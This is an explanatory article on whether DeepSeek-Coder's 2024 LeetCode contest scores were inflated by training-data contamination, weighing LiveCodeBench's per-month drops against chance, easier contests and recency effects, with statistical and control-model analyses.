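# DeepSeek-Coder's LeetCode contest test and the question of training-data contamination

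## What the DeepSeek-Coder report tested and what it found

DeepSeek-Coder is a family of language models for writing computer code. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built the models with researchers at Peking University and released them for anyone to download in late 2023. In January 2024, Guo, Zhu and colleagues published a technical report, *DeepSeek-Coder*, which describes how they gathered the training data and compares the models with rivals on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems scored automatically. One benchmark was new and contained 180 problems from contests on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews and compete at solving puzzles.

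The developers took their problems from LeetCode contests held between July 2023 and January 2024, to keep the problems and their solutions out of the training data. After reporting the scores, they warned that they could not rule out that some test problems had reached the training data, noting that DeepSeek-Coder and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo had both scored higher on the July and August contests.

### Contamination, training cutoffs and pass@1

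Contamination, or leakage, means that a model's training data contains test problems, their solutions or close variants. A language model learns by predicting text, and it can memorize some of that text nearly word for word. If the text includes a test problem and its solution, the model can pass by recall, and the score no longer measures skill.

Code models are especially exposed to contamination because programmers post their solutions online. Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI faced this problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. They wrote every problem by hand because their models were trained on code from GitHub, the main public host for code, which already held solutions to problems from many sources. For example, more than ten public repositories (project folders) contained solutions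 to problems from Codeforces, another contest site.

Writing the problems by hand protected HumanEval from contamination only until people began copying them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which base models answered one HumanEval problem and then kept generating. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other problems from the set that were not in its input. Over the whole test, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, including reference solutions, while DeepSeek's V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

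*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact contamination, where the training data contain a test item verbatim, from semantic contamination, where they contain the item in different words. It also defines domain-level contamination, where the training data merely come from the same source as the test. That last definition is too broad to be much use here, because any model trained on GitHub has learned from years of old LeetCode problems, much as a human contestant has. The dispute over July and August is about the particular problems set in those months.

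The usual protection against contamination is to test a model on problems published after its training cutoff, the date after which its developer collected no more training data. Those problems cannot have leaked into the training data if the stated cutoff is right. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn against treating cutoffs as guarantees, because developers publish them to tell users where a model's knowledge becomes unreliable. A stated cutoff may cover only the first and largest stage of training, while later stages use newer data. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the reported cutoff from the effective one, the date up to which a model actually knows a given resource, and finds that the two differ drastically for many models. Paleka and colleagues point out that the only firm limit is the release date, at least for a model whose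 weights (its learned numbers) stay fixed afterwards.

The scores are pass@1 figures, which give the share of problems a model solves with one generated program per problem. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. Chen and colleagues define a more general version for *k* attempts. They generate *n* programs for a problem, count the *c* that pass, and compute 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The result is the chance that a random draw of *k* programs includes at least one that passes, and they average it over all problems. For *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c*/*n*, so with a single program per problem the average is the fraction solved.

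### The models and the 180 problems

DeepSeek-Coder came in three main sizes, with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Guo and colleagues trained each from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The data was 87% source code in 87 programming languages, 10% English text about code and 3% general Chinese text. This produced base models, which are good at continuing text and code. The developers then trained each base model on about 2 billion tokens of example requests and answers to produce an instruction-tuned version, which responds to requests. Only the instruction-tuned versions appear in the LeetCode results.

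The developers collected 100 test cases for each contest problem. The prompt consisted of the problem description, the sentence "Please complete the code below to solve the above problem", and a Python code template to fill in.

LeetCode labels its problems by difficulty, and the 180 comprised 45 easy, 91 medium and 44 hard ones. The developers seem to have used whole contests rather than selecting individual problems. Doocs' *LeetCode Contest*, a listing of past contests, shows four problems in each, so 180 problems would fill 45 contests with roughly one easy, two medium and one hard problem apiece, which looks like the usual mix. The usage instructions in DeepSeek's *LeetCode Contest Benchmark* contain file names beginning "20240121-Jul", which probably means the collection runs from July to 21 January 2024. LeetCode holds one contest every week and another every two weeks, which also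 comes to about 45 over that period.

### The scores

| Model | Easy (45) | Medium (91) | Hard (44) | All (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Instruct 34B | 24.4% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 6.7B | 44.4% | 12.1% | 9.1% | 19.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46.7% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 33B | 57.8% | 22.0% | 9.1% | 27.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 73.3% | 31.9% | 25.0% | 40.6% |

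The 33B model solved 27.8% of the problems, about three times the share of CodeLlama-Instruct 34B, an open model of similar size from Meta. Guo and colleagues emphasized that it was the only open model in the comparison to beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was well ahead of both. The 33B model solved 50 problems and GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 42. The 33B model gained its lead on the easy and medium problems; on the hard ones, it solved four and GPT-3.5-Turbo solved seven. A modest amount of leakage could account for a lead of eight problems, so contamination is directly relevant to one of the report's main claims.

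The developers also tried asking their own models and the two from OpenAI to write a step-by-step outline before the code, a form of chain-of-thought prompting. They strongly recommended it for hard tasks, but the measured effect was small. The 33B model rose from 27.8% to 28.9%, a net gain of two problems. It solved two fewer easy problems, three more medium ones and one more hard one. The 6.7B model rose from 19.4% to 21.1% overall but solved only two hard problems, down from four. GPT-4-Turbo gained about one percentage point, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score did not change.

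These results are out of date. *LeetCodeDataset* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a later model that reasons at length before answering, solved 65.2% of 256 LeetCode problems released after 1 July 2024, and 41.9% of the hard ones. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different problems, but the 2024 table no longer shows what models can do and is now of interest for its method.

The same 33B instruction-tuned model scored 79.3% on HumanEval. The LeetCode problems are much harder, so the fall to 27.8% is not by itself evidence that the model had memorised HumanEval. Chen and colleagues compare some HumanEval problems to simple interview questions. A typical one asks for the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list, which takes one line of Python. HumanEval also checks each answer with fewer than eight tests on average, against 100 per problem in the LeetCode set, so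 a faulty program is more likely to pass HumanEval's checks. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell by about as much, from 76.2% to 23.3%. Difficulty also affected results within the LeetCode set, where the 33B model solved more than half of the easy problems and fewer than one in ten of the hard ones.

Comparing many models can reveal more. Using *LiveCodeBench*, a benchmark of dated contest problems, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) found a group of models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, that did well on HumanEval but poorly on the newer problems. They suspected overfitting to HumanEval. Even so, that pattern would be evidence about leakage of HumanEval, while the DeepSeek-Coder report warns about the LeetCode problems.

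### The caveat

After giving the LeetCode scores, Guo and colleagues warn that, despite their efforts to find recent problems, "the possibility of data contamination cannot be entirely ruled out." They report that GPT-4-Turbo and the DeepSeek-Coder models scored higher on the contests held in July and August, and they ask other researchers to keep contamination in mind when using the released problems.

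The DeepSeek-Coder report gives no monthly scores, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or whether it held for all three sizes of the model. It also doesn't say how GPT-3.5-Turbo or CodeLlama did in the same months, which would have helped to show whether the July and August problems were easier. If the contests were spread evenly, those two months supplied only about fifty of the 180 problems, so the difference could also be due to chance. The developers compared months within a single benchmark, all of it newer than the stated training data, and did not compare new problems with a separate set of older ones.

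The DeepSeek-Coder team published the problems and the scoring code, so others could calculate monthly results. Jain and colleagues soon published month-by-month curves from their own collection of LeetCode problems.

### What the developers disclosed about the training data

Taken at face value, the stated dates rule out leakage. Guo and colleagues collected public GitHub repositories "created before February 2023", and the earliest contest in the benchmark was in July, five months later. OpenAI said GPT-4-Turbo's knowledge of world events ended in April 2023, also before the first contest. If both statements are accurate and complete, the July problems were as new to these models as the January ones, and contamination cannot explain a better score in July. The caveat is therefore puzzling, because the developers knew their own data and still thought leakage possible.

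The February 2023 cutoff applies to the date a repository was created, and owners can keep adding files for years afterward. A collection of LeetCode solutions started in 2020 and updated after every contest would meet the cutoff but could contain solutions from July 2023. Whether such files got into the training data depends on when the developers copied the repositories from GitHub, and they gave no date for that. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote more strictly that the pre-training data "only includes code created before February 2023". That would exclude the later files, if it describes what they did and isn't just shorthand for the repository rule. They made the stricter statement to show that CrossCodeEval, a benchmark built from repositories dating from March to June 2023, could not have leaked into the training data.

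Neither version covers everything that went into the models. The English text, which came from GitHub's documentation files and from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, is undated. So is the instruction data, which Guo and colleagues describe only as high-quality human instructions in a standard format. A few hundred recent contest problems would be a tiny part of its 2 billion tokens. In an appendix, the developers show the model solving a LeetCode problem from November 2023, and they call it new to the model because it appeared "after our data collection". This remark is equally consistent with data collection that ended in February or in October.

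The developers also filtered their code for test material using n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or symbols. They removed any piece of code that shared a run of ten with a test item. For test strings shorter than ten but at least three long, they required an exact match. They name four sources whose problems and solutions they filtered this way: HumanEval, MBPP (a set of basic Python problems), and the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. They do not name LeetCode. The filter could not have covered the whole LeetCode set, since many of its problems did not exist when the developers trained the models. It could in principle have caught problems from July and August if the developers had included them.

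Filters of this kind are also known to miss some contamination. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a much more recent family of open models, describes a search for runs of eight tokens that, by its own account, will miss any paraphrased or translated test item. A contest solution on GitHub is often just code, in the programmer's own style and perhaps in Java or C++, with none of the problem's wording, so a filter built from the problem text would let it through.

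Epoch AI's *DeepSeek Coder 33B* dates the model's release to 2 November 2023. Assuming that Guo and colleagues tested the released weights, no problems from later contests can have leaked into the 33B model, even through its instruction data. Any leaked problems must have come from contests held between July and 2 November.

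## The case that the earlier problems were in the training data

The main evidence that LeetCode problems leaked into DeepSeek-Coder's training data comes from LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues first released in March 2024, two months after the DeepSeek-Coder report. They found that the 33B model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones. Its scores on problems from another contest site stayed fairly level, and so did several rival models' scores on the same LeetCode problems. Leakage would explain all three results.

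### How LiveCodeBench compares periods

Jain and colleagues gathered 511 problems for LiveCodeBench from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. Of these, 235 came from LeetCode, 267 from the Japanese site AtCoder and nine from Codeforces. Each problem carries the date of its contest, so a user can compare a model's scores on problems from different periods. Where a developer had published no training cutoff, they used the model's release date.

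Each model wrote ten programs per problem, all of which counted toward its pass@1 score. Prompts for LeetCode problems included the site's starter code, as in DeepSeek's own test. LeetCode keeps its full tests private, so the team had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that generate test inputs. For some of the more recent problems, they also added tests that LeetCode's grader had used to reject programs. These tests may have made the newer problems slightly harder to pass, though they would have done so for every model.

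The benchmark has three tasks besides writing a program from scratch. In self-repair, a model tries to fix its own faulty program after seeing the error. In code execution, it predicts the output of a program someone else wrote. In test output prediction, it reads a problem and an input and must give the correct answer without writing code.

### The drop after August 2023

The instruction-tuned 33B model scored far lower on LeetCode problems published after August 2023. The base model's pass@1 fell even further, from about 60% on problems from May to about 0% on those from September, according to Jain and colleagues.

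The 60% is the more suspicious of the two numbers. GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger model, solved only 40.6% of DeepSeek's 180 LeetCode problems. The 33B base model itself scored 13.9% on LiveCodeBench problems from September onward, across all sites. These are different sets of problems, and those from May could have been easier, but a base model seems unlikely to have reached 60% on skill alone.

The base model's drop also helps show where the leak occurred. The base model was not trained on DeepSeek's instruction-tuning examples, so any LeetCode solutions in them could have raised only the tuned model's scores. If leakage caused the base model's drop, the problems or their solutions must have been in the pretraining data, and every model that DeepSeek built on that base would have inherited the contamination. Jain and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

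Monthly scores like these are noisy. LiveCodeBench has about 18 LeetCode problems per month, and for a model that solves 30% of such problems, the standard error on one month's score is about 11 percentage points, so a 20-point swing between two months would be unremarkable. September's zero was probably partly bad luck, since the same base model solved 39.4% of the easy problems from September onward. Still, the 60-point gap is about four times the standard error of the difference between two such months. Jain and colleagues chose those months after seeing the results, which overstates the gap's significance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

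In the version of their paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025, Jain and colleagues grouped the results into two-month periods of about 40 LeetCode problems each, and the instruction-tuned model's score still dropped after August. They show its scores over time only in charts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The May figure is also limited because DeepSeek's 180 problems begin in July. The figure suggests that older LeetCode problems leaked, but the case that problems from July and August leaked depends mainly on the tuned model's curve. That curve does not independently confirm what Guo and colleagues noticed, because the two benchmarks draw on many of the same contests. LiveCodeBench's main contribution is to allow comparisons with other tasks, sites and models.

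The tuned model's drop recurs in self-repair, code execution and test output prediction, which rules out a quirk in how the team scored newly written programs. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the later problems were harder, since all the tasks draw on the same LeetCode contests. The drop in test output prediction hints that the leaked material may have included the problem statements. The team took the inputs for that task from worked examples in LeetCode's statements, which also give the answers. A model that had seen the statements could recall those answers, while one that had seen only solution code would have less relevant material to recall.

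### AtCoder and the other models

Jain and colleagues found that scores on AtCoder problems stayed relatively stable across the months, "with the possible exception of May and June." If the 33B model were worse at new problems in general, its scores should have dropped on both sites. The contrast suggests a cause specific to LeetCode, such as LeetCode solutions in the training data.

AtCoder solutions may also have leaked into the training data, with a less visible effect on scores. A LeetCode prompt includes starter code with a function name specific to the problem, such as "minimumCoins". A working LeetCode solution has to use that name, so the name is a strong cue for a model that has memorized the solution. AtCoder programs read plain input and need no particular function name, so a memorized solution would be harder to recall. This is a guess about how recall works in these models, but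 it makes level AtCoder scores weak evidence that the training data contained no AtCoder material.

Harder LeetCode contests from September onward could also cause scores to drop on that site alone. The other models' scores help test this explanation, because harder problems should have lowered them too. The table gives the cutoffs that LiveCodeBench assigned and what it first reported.

| Model | Assigned cutoff | LeetCode scores over time |
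|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 30 August 2023 | Sharp drop after August 2023 |
| GPT-4o | 30 October 2023 | Drop from November 2023 |
| Codestral | 31 January 2024 | Drop after January 2024 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 30 April 2023 | No drastic change |
| Claude 3 | 30 April 2023 | No drastic change |

GPT-4-Turbo is the best gauge of difficulty because all the problems are newer than its stated cutoff, so leakage should not have inflated its scores in the early months. Guo and colleagues reported that it scored higher in July and August, which may mean those contests were somewhat easier. But Jain and colleagues did not consider the change in its scores drastic, and a change that small can't explain a drop as large as the base model's.

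The case of Claude 3, a family of models from Anthropic, is less clear. Jain and colleagues give its cutoff as April 2023 in one place and August 2023 in another. In the 2025 version of their paper, they also list it among the models with a stark drop after April 2024, but still say elsewhere that its scores did not vary significantly. A drop in the spring of 2024 would not affect the relevant comparison, between the summer and autumn of 2023.

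The best argument for leakage may be that other models' scores also dropped, but at different times, each near the model's own assigned cutoff. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored lower on problems published after its official cutoff, and its drop came about two months after DeepSeek-Coder's. Codestral, a code model from the French company Mistral, fell from 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. A single jump in problem difficulty would have lowered every model's score in the same month. The different timing is what one would expect if each model had seen problems up to a different date.

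Codestral is weaker evidence for this pattern than GPT-4o. Its two scores seem to cover all the sites together, and if the problems were spread evenly over the months, the scores differ by a little under two standard errors. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), a study of programming in functional languages, gives some support for GPT-4o's drop. It sorted a different set of tasks by release date and found that GPT-4o did worse on those published after its cutoff. In Java, its pass@1 was 52.0% before the cutoff and 32.8% after it. In Scala, the score dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%, but it stayed level in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. That fits leakage, since fewer solutions in those languages would have been available to leak, but the OCaml and Haskell scores were low throughout and so had less room to fall.

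None of these comparisons formally adjusts for how hard the problems were in each period. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), a later reanalysis of LiveCodeBench scores, makes this adjustment using control models with different training cutoffs.

Another benchmark adds only weak evidence of leakage. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (Majdoub and Ben Charrada, 2024) tested five open models on 4,253 faulty programs made from LeetCode solutions. The instruction-tuned 33B DeepSeek-Coder fixed the most, 66.7%, although its listed HumanEval score was the second lowest of the five. Memorizing LeetCode solutions might well produce this pattern. But the listed score, 69.2%, is an average over eight programming languages in the results of Guo and colleagues. In Python, the language of the original HumanEval, the model scored 79.3%, close to the best of the other four, so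 most of the anomaly disappears. WizardCoder-33B, which other developers trained from DeepSeek's base model, should have inherited any leaked solutions, yet it fixed only 55.4%.

### When the data collection could have ended

Jain and colleagues say that DeepSeek released its models in September 2023, and note that the drop comes right before that date. Majdoub and Ben Charrada repeat the September date, but it appears to be wrong for the 33B model. Epoch AI gives 2 November, and Li, Du and Li (2025), who needed the date for their own contamination check in *Enhancing Large Language Models in Long Code Translation*, also place the release of the weights in November.

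The correction removes a coincidence that made the leakage account look neater than it was. It also undermines the 30 August cutoff, which the LiveCodeBench team seem to have derived from the supposed September release, using their rule for models without a published cutoff. Guo and colleagues give only one collection date, February 2023. There is therefore no independent evidence that data collection ended in August, and the main reason to suspect that it did is the drop itself.

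The November date makes leakage in pretraining easier to believe. A 33B model released in September could hardly have learned August's solutions during pretraining, because developers have to collect most of their data before they train on it. A release on 2 November leaves about two months after the last August contest to prepare the data, train the model on 2 trillion tokens and tune it, which is tight but possible. There would have been more time to include solutions from May and June, the months for which the base model's score was most suspicious.

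### How the solutions could have got in

GitHub is the most obvious way the earlier problems could have entered the training data. Guo and colleagues' cutoff for repositories applies only to their creation date, so an old collection of LeetCode solutions could meet it and still contain later additions. If DeepSeek copied such collections at the end of August 2023, the base model's scores would fall on problems from September onward, as they did.

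The wording of the rule suggests this could have happened, but no one has shown that it did. The developers' stricter statement, that the code itself predates February 2023, would rule it out if accurate.

Guo and colleagues prepared the code in two ways that would have made any leaked solutions easier to memorize. First, they removed near-duplicates by comparing whole repositories rather than single files. Hundreds of programmers may post almost the same answer to a contest problem, and a file-by-file comparison would have discarded many of the copies. Comparing whole repositories would keep them as long as the repositories differed overall, so the model could have been trained on one solution many times. Second, they put each file's path in a comment at the top of the file. Programmers often name solution files after the problem, and in those cases the comment would have linked the solution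 to the problem's title.

Solutions could also have entered pretraining through the undated English text, which includes GitHub files written in Markdown, a format for documentation. Programmers use Markdown to write up contest problems, often with the problem, an explanation and the code on one page. Such pages would have supplied the worked examples as well as the solutions, which would fit the drop in test output prediction. This route is perhaps easier to reconcile with what the developers wrote, because their statement about the age of the code could still be true.

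The instruction data is a third possibility, since contest problems with worked answers are well suited to instruction tuning. It could have added to the tuned model's advantage on older problems, but it cannot explain the base model's drop.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) provides independent evidence that solutions on GitHub can raise scores in this way. It tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces and from Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles. The models did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub if those problems were published before the models' cutoff in September 2021, but the study found no significant association for later problems. If the models had done better only because popular problems were easier, the association should have persisted after the cutoff. The study did not test DeepSeek-Coder or LeetCode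 problems, so it is not direct evidence about DeepSeek-Coder's scores.

Jain and colleagues inferred leakage from scores alone, so they wrote that the earlier problems "might indeed be contaminated." Direct evidence would require the training data, and DeepSeek released the model's weights but not the text it was trained on. Searching that text for the function names from the July and August contests would be simple, but only DeepSeek could do it.

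## The case that the difference has other causes

Without access to the training data, the case for leakage depends on test scores, and a model can score lower on later contests for reasons other than leakage. The contests of July and August 2023 may have been easier than the later ones. The difference may also have been due to chance, since those two months supplied only about fifty problems. There may also have been a recency effect, in which a model does better on material dated near its cutoff because it legitimately knows more about that period.

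### Easier contests

Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, like their own models, scored higher on the problems from July and August. If GPT-4-Turbo's stated cutoff of April 2023 is right, its training data included none of the problems, and the obvious explanation for its higher scores is that the July and August problems were easier. Easier problems would have raised DeepSeek-Coder's scores too, without contamination in either model.

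Alternatively, GPT-4-Turbo may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI released it in November 2023, so a later stage of training could have included solutions from the summer. GPT-3.5-Turbo's unpublished monthly scores would help to distinguish leakage from easier contests. Its training cutoff was September 2021, so it should have done better in July and August if those contests were easier, but not if leakage caused the other models' gains.

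A change in the mix of LeetCode's difficulty labels almost certainly doesn't explain the difference. The totals for each label match the usual contest mix almost exactly, so the mix probably hardly changed from month to month. It would also have had to change a lot to matter. The 33B model solved 57.8% of the easy problems and 22.0% of the medium ones, so for the mix alone to raise its summer score by ten points, about 15 of the fifty or so problems would have had to be easy instead of medium.

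Problems with the same difficulty label can differ a lot. GeeksforGeeks' *Contest Experience*, one contestant's account of the LeetCode contest held on 19 August 2023, lists times of 8 minutes for one medium problem and 25 for the other. A run of easier medium problems would raise scores without changing the labels.

Contestants' results offer a way to check this. zerotrac's *Leetcode Problem Rating Project* uses them to estimate the difficulty of each contest problem, with a method based on the Elo rating system used in chess. Its creator describes the ratings as imperfect but good enough for comparing problems. They cover the whole period of DeepSeek's benchmark, so averaging them by month would show whether the July and August problems were easier for people. This would not quite settle whether those problems were easier for language models, which may struggle with different things.

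Contests seem to have become harder over the longer run. Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie of Northwestern University remark in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that later contests in LiveCodeBench are harder. But their data run from May 2023 to April 2025 and come from several sites, so they offer little evidence on whether LeetCode's problems became harder between August and September 2023.

The main reply to the easier-contests explanation is that GPT-4-Turbo's performance on LiveCodeBench stayed roughly steady while DeepSeek-Coder's fell. If the two models respond to easier problems in about the same way, this limits how much of the difference easier contests can explain.

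The scores by difficulty label suggest that an easier set of contests would have raised both models' scores by broadly similar amounts. From medium to easy problems, the pass rate rises by 36 points for DeepSeek-Coder 33B and 41 for GPT-4-Turbo. From hard to medium, it rises by 13 and 7 points respectively. Easier problems could therefore explain GPT-4-Turbo's gain and a similar gain for DeepSeek-Coder, but not a much larger fall in DeepSeek-Coder's score alone.

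If GPT-4-Turbo had seen the summer's problems, the reply would be stronger. Leakage would have inflated GPT-4-Turbo's early scores, so comparing the two models would understate any leakage in DeepSeek-Coder. Zhang and Stadie make the same point about the control models in their tests.

### Chance

The contest calendar gives a good estimate of the number of problems in each period. CLIST, a site that tracks programming contests, dates LeetCode's Weekly Contest 359 to 20 August 2023 and its Biweekly Contest 112 to 2 September. Counting backwards and forwards from those dates gives 13 contests with 52 problems in July and August, and 32 contests with 128 problems from 2 September to 21 January. The total is exactly 180, the number of problems in the test, so the split is probably right.

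Suppose that the 33B model had the same chance of solving a problem in both periods, equal to its overall pass rate of 27.8%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then

√(0.278 × 0.722 × (1/52 + 1/128)) ≈ 0.074,

or 7.4 percentage points. By the usual 5% standard, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is about 14 points. The same calculation for the other models gives:

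| Model | Overall pass@1 | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 6.7B | 19.4% | 6.5 points | 12.8 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct 33B | 27.8% | 7.4 points | 14.4 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40.6% | 8.1 points | 15.8 points |

The 33B model solved 50 problems in all. If its success rate had been constant, about 14 of them would have come from July and August. For the difference between the two periods to be statistically significant, the model would have had to solve about 20 problems from those months, or 38% of them, against 23% of the later ones. Guo and colleagues may have seen a difference that large, but "higher scores" could equally describe a gap of five percentage points.

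The calculation treats the problems as independent draws from one pool, which slightly overstates the noise because the contests keep the mix of labels steady. Allowing for the labels reduces the standard error to 6.7 points and the threshold to about 13. But the developers seem to have singled out July and August after looking at the results. Seven months of scores offer several chances to find a run of high scores, so a fair threshold would be higher than the one in the table.

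Luck could favour several models at once, because the models all attempted the same problems and the three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder share most of their training data. If the summer contests happened to contain more problems that suit language models, every model would have benefited, and chance and easier contests would be the same explanation.

However, the fact that chance could explain the gap is only weak evidence against a leak, because a test this small could easily miss one. Zhang and Stadie use a rule of thumb that a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2.8 standard errors, which for the 33B model is about 21 points. A smaller leak could still have mattered. If the model had solved 19 of the summer's problems, the gap would have been 12 points and not significant, but the model would still have solved about six more problems than expected from its later success rate.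 Its whole lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo was eight problems.

Chance could therefore reasonably explain the difference that Guo and colleagues noted, since they gave no figures, but it does not explain well the base model's much larger drop on LiveCodeBench.

### The recency argument

Zhang and Stadie are mainly concerned with backtests, in which researchers ask a model to forecast events that have already happened and score its answers. A model whose training data included an outcome can appear to be a good forecaster. The standard check for this, also used with LiveCodeBench, compares scores from before and after the training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie argue that this check is uninformative.

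Their objection is based on the recency effect. Training data cover recent periods more densely, and the model's knowledge then goes out of date. Its forecasts may therefore get worse as the questions get further from the cutoff, even without a leak.

They showed this with five leading models and questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark built partly from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its documented cutoff, which left between 332 and 767 questions per model. If the documented cutoffs were right, none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and applied the standard check.

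The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They measured how much each model improved on the crowd's forecast for the same question. Four of the five models improved on the crowd significantly more in the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor using the standard check would have flagged all four for leakage.

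The exception was MiniMax-M3, which had the latest cutoff, January 2026, and so the shortest span of questions. When the researchers restricted all five models to that span, March to July 2026, every gap became small and statistically insignificant. GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the size of a gap depends on how much time the questions cover. They also say the result supports the documented cutoffs, since a model with an understated cutoff should have kept its gap.

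The demonstration is better evidence that clean models can fail the check than of why they fail it. A gradual change in the kind of question on ForecastBench could also produce a gap over a long span and none over a short one. Whether the cause was recency or the questions themselves hardly matters for the dispute about DeepSeek-Coder, because if a gap can appear without leakage, better scores in July and August do not prove leakage.

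### Why more scores would not settle it

Zhang and Stadie also prove that before-and-after scores alone cannot show how much a model gained from leakage. They assume only that leakage cannot worsen a model's average score before the cutoff and has no effect after it. The model's observed average error on the earlier questions, *m*, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals *m*₀ − *L*, where *m*₀ is the error the model would have made using only legitimate knowledge and *L* is the reduction due to leakage. The test measures only *m*, so it cannot determine *m*₀ or *L*.

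If the honest error was *m* + *t*(1 − *m*), where *t* is any number between 0 and 1, then leakage must have lowered it by *t*(1 − *m*) to give the observed error *m*. At *t* = 0 there was no leakage, and at *t* = 1 the model would have got everything wrong without it. Every value in between fits the scores equally well. Testing more questions gives a more precise value of *m* but does not narrow the range of possible leakage.

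The proof also works for pass@1, with the share of unsolved problems as the error. Suppose a model solves 38% of problems from before its cutoff and 24% of those from after it. Leakage added exactly 14 points only if the model would also have solved 24% of the earlier problems without it. If the earlier problems were easier, or its training had prepared it better for them, the model might have solved 38% of them without leakage. If they were harder, leakage might have added far more than 14 points. For the same reason, equal scores in the two periods would not show that a model was uncontaminated.

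The theorem applies to one model's scores alone. Zhang and Stadie say that leakage can be measured with outside information, such as the scores of a control model that had no access to the leaked material. The control need not be as capable as the model under test, but without leakage both models' scores would have to change by the same amount between the two periods. Jain and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek-Coder with GPT-4-Turbo was an informal version of this method. The theorem therefore weakens any inference from DeepSeek-Coder's summer scores alone much more than it weakens the comparison.

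### Recency and programming problems

The recency effect was tested in the five models only on forecasts, so its size on LeetCode has to be inferred, and there is good reason to expect it to be much smaller. To forecast whether a country will enter a recession, a model needs recent information about its economy, whereas a contest problem contains nearly everything the solver needs. One problem from the contest of 19 August 2023 asks for the number of pairs in a list whose sum is below a target. Another calls for digit dynamic programming, which counts numbers with some property by building them up one digit at a time. Programmers were using both ideas long before 2023, and knowing what happened that summer would not have helped.

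Recency could still matter a little. Contest setters may return to a theme for a few months, so a model trained on spring problems might do better on summer problems than on winter ones. These habits would probably change gradually, so scores should decline slowly, but Jain and colleagues found a sharp drop after August.

The dates also weaken the recency explanation. The stated cutoffs of DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4-Turbo are only two months apart, so a recency effect should have lowered both models' scores at a similar rate during 2023. It might explain the modest summer advantage that Guo and colleagues saw in both models, but not a steep fall in only one. A steep fall after August would make more sense if DeepSeek's data ran until about August. But then the data could also have included solutions that programmers posted after the July and August contests, which would be the suspected leakage.

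## Experiments that bear on the dispute

Almost all the later evidence comes from models other than DeepSeek-Coder, but it is still relevant. Some of these experiments separate the effects of leakage from those of difficulty or recency better than Jain and colleagues could, and others measure how much leaked material raises a score.

### Drops at a model's own cutoff

If leakage causes the drop in scores on problems released after a model's training cutoff, each model's scores should fall at its own cutoff, even after allowing for changes in problem difficulty. Zhang and Stadie tested this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, using LiveCodeBench scores on problems from May 2023 to April 2025.

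For each date, they measured how much better the model did on problems published in the 160 days before it than on those published in the 160 days after. They then subtracted the same difference for control models whose cutoffs they placed after the last problem. The controls may have seen problems from the whole period, but their exposure should not have changed at the date under test, so a change in their scores should reflect a change in difficulty.

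GPT-4o had an advantage of 9.0 percentage points on problems from before its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an advantage of 9.5 points on problems from before its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the other five dates. The separate dates match what Jain and colleagues saw, and this analysis also adjusts for problem difficulty.

GPT-4o's result is firmer than Claude's. It stayed significant when Zhang and Stadie compared problems of similar difficulty, while Claude's shrank to 7.9 points and narrowly lost significance. GPT-4o's jump was about the same size in shorter windows, but significant only in windows of at least 160 days on each side.

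DeepSeek-R1 may be a poor control at October 2023, because *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists that month as the cutoff for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. This hardly affects the result, since GPT-4o's jump was 8.6 points relative to DeepSeek-R1 alone and 9.4 relative to the other control, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zhang and Stadie then tested four newer models, using one program per problem and different controls.

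| Model | Documented cutoff | Jump at that date | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | +9.0 points | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | +9.5 points | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | May 2024 | +0.5 points | No |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | +5.1 points | No |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 points | Yes, in the wrong direction |
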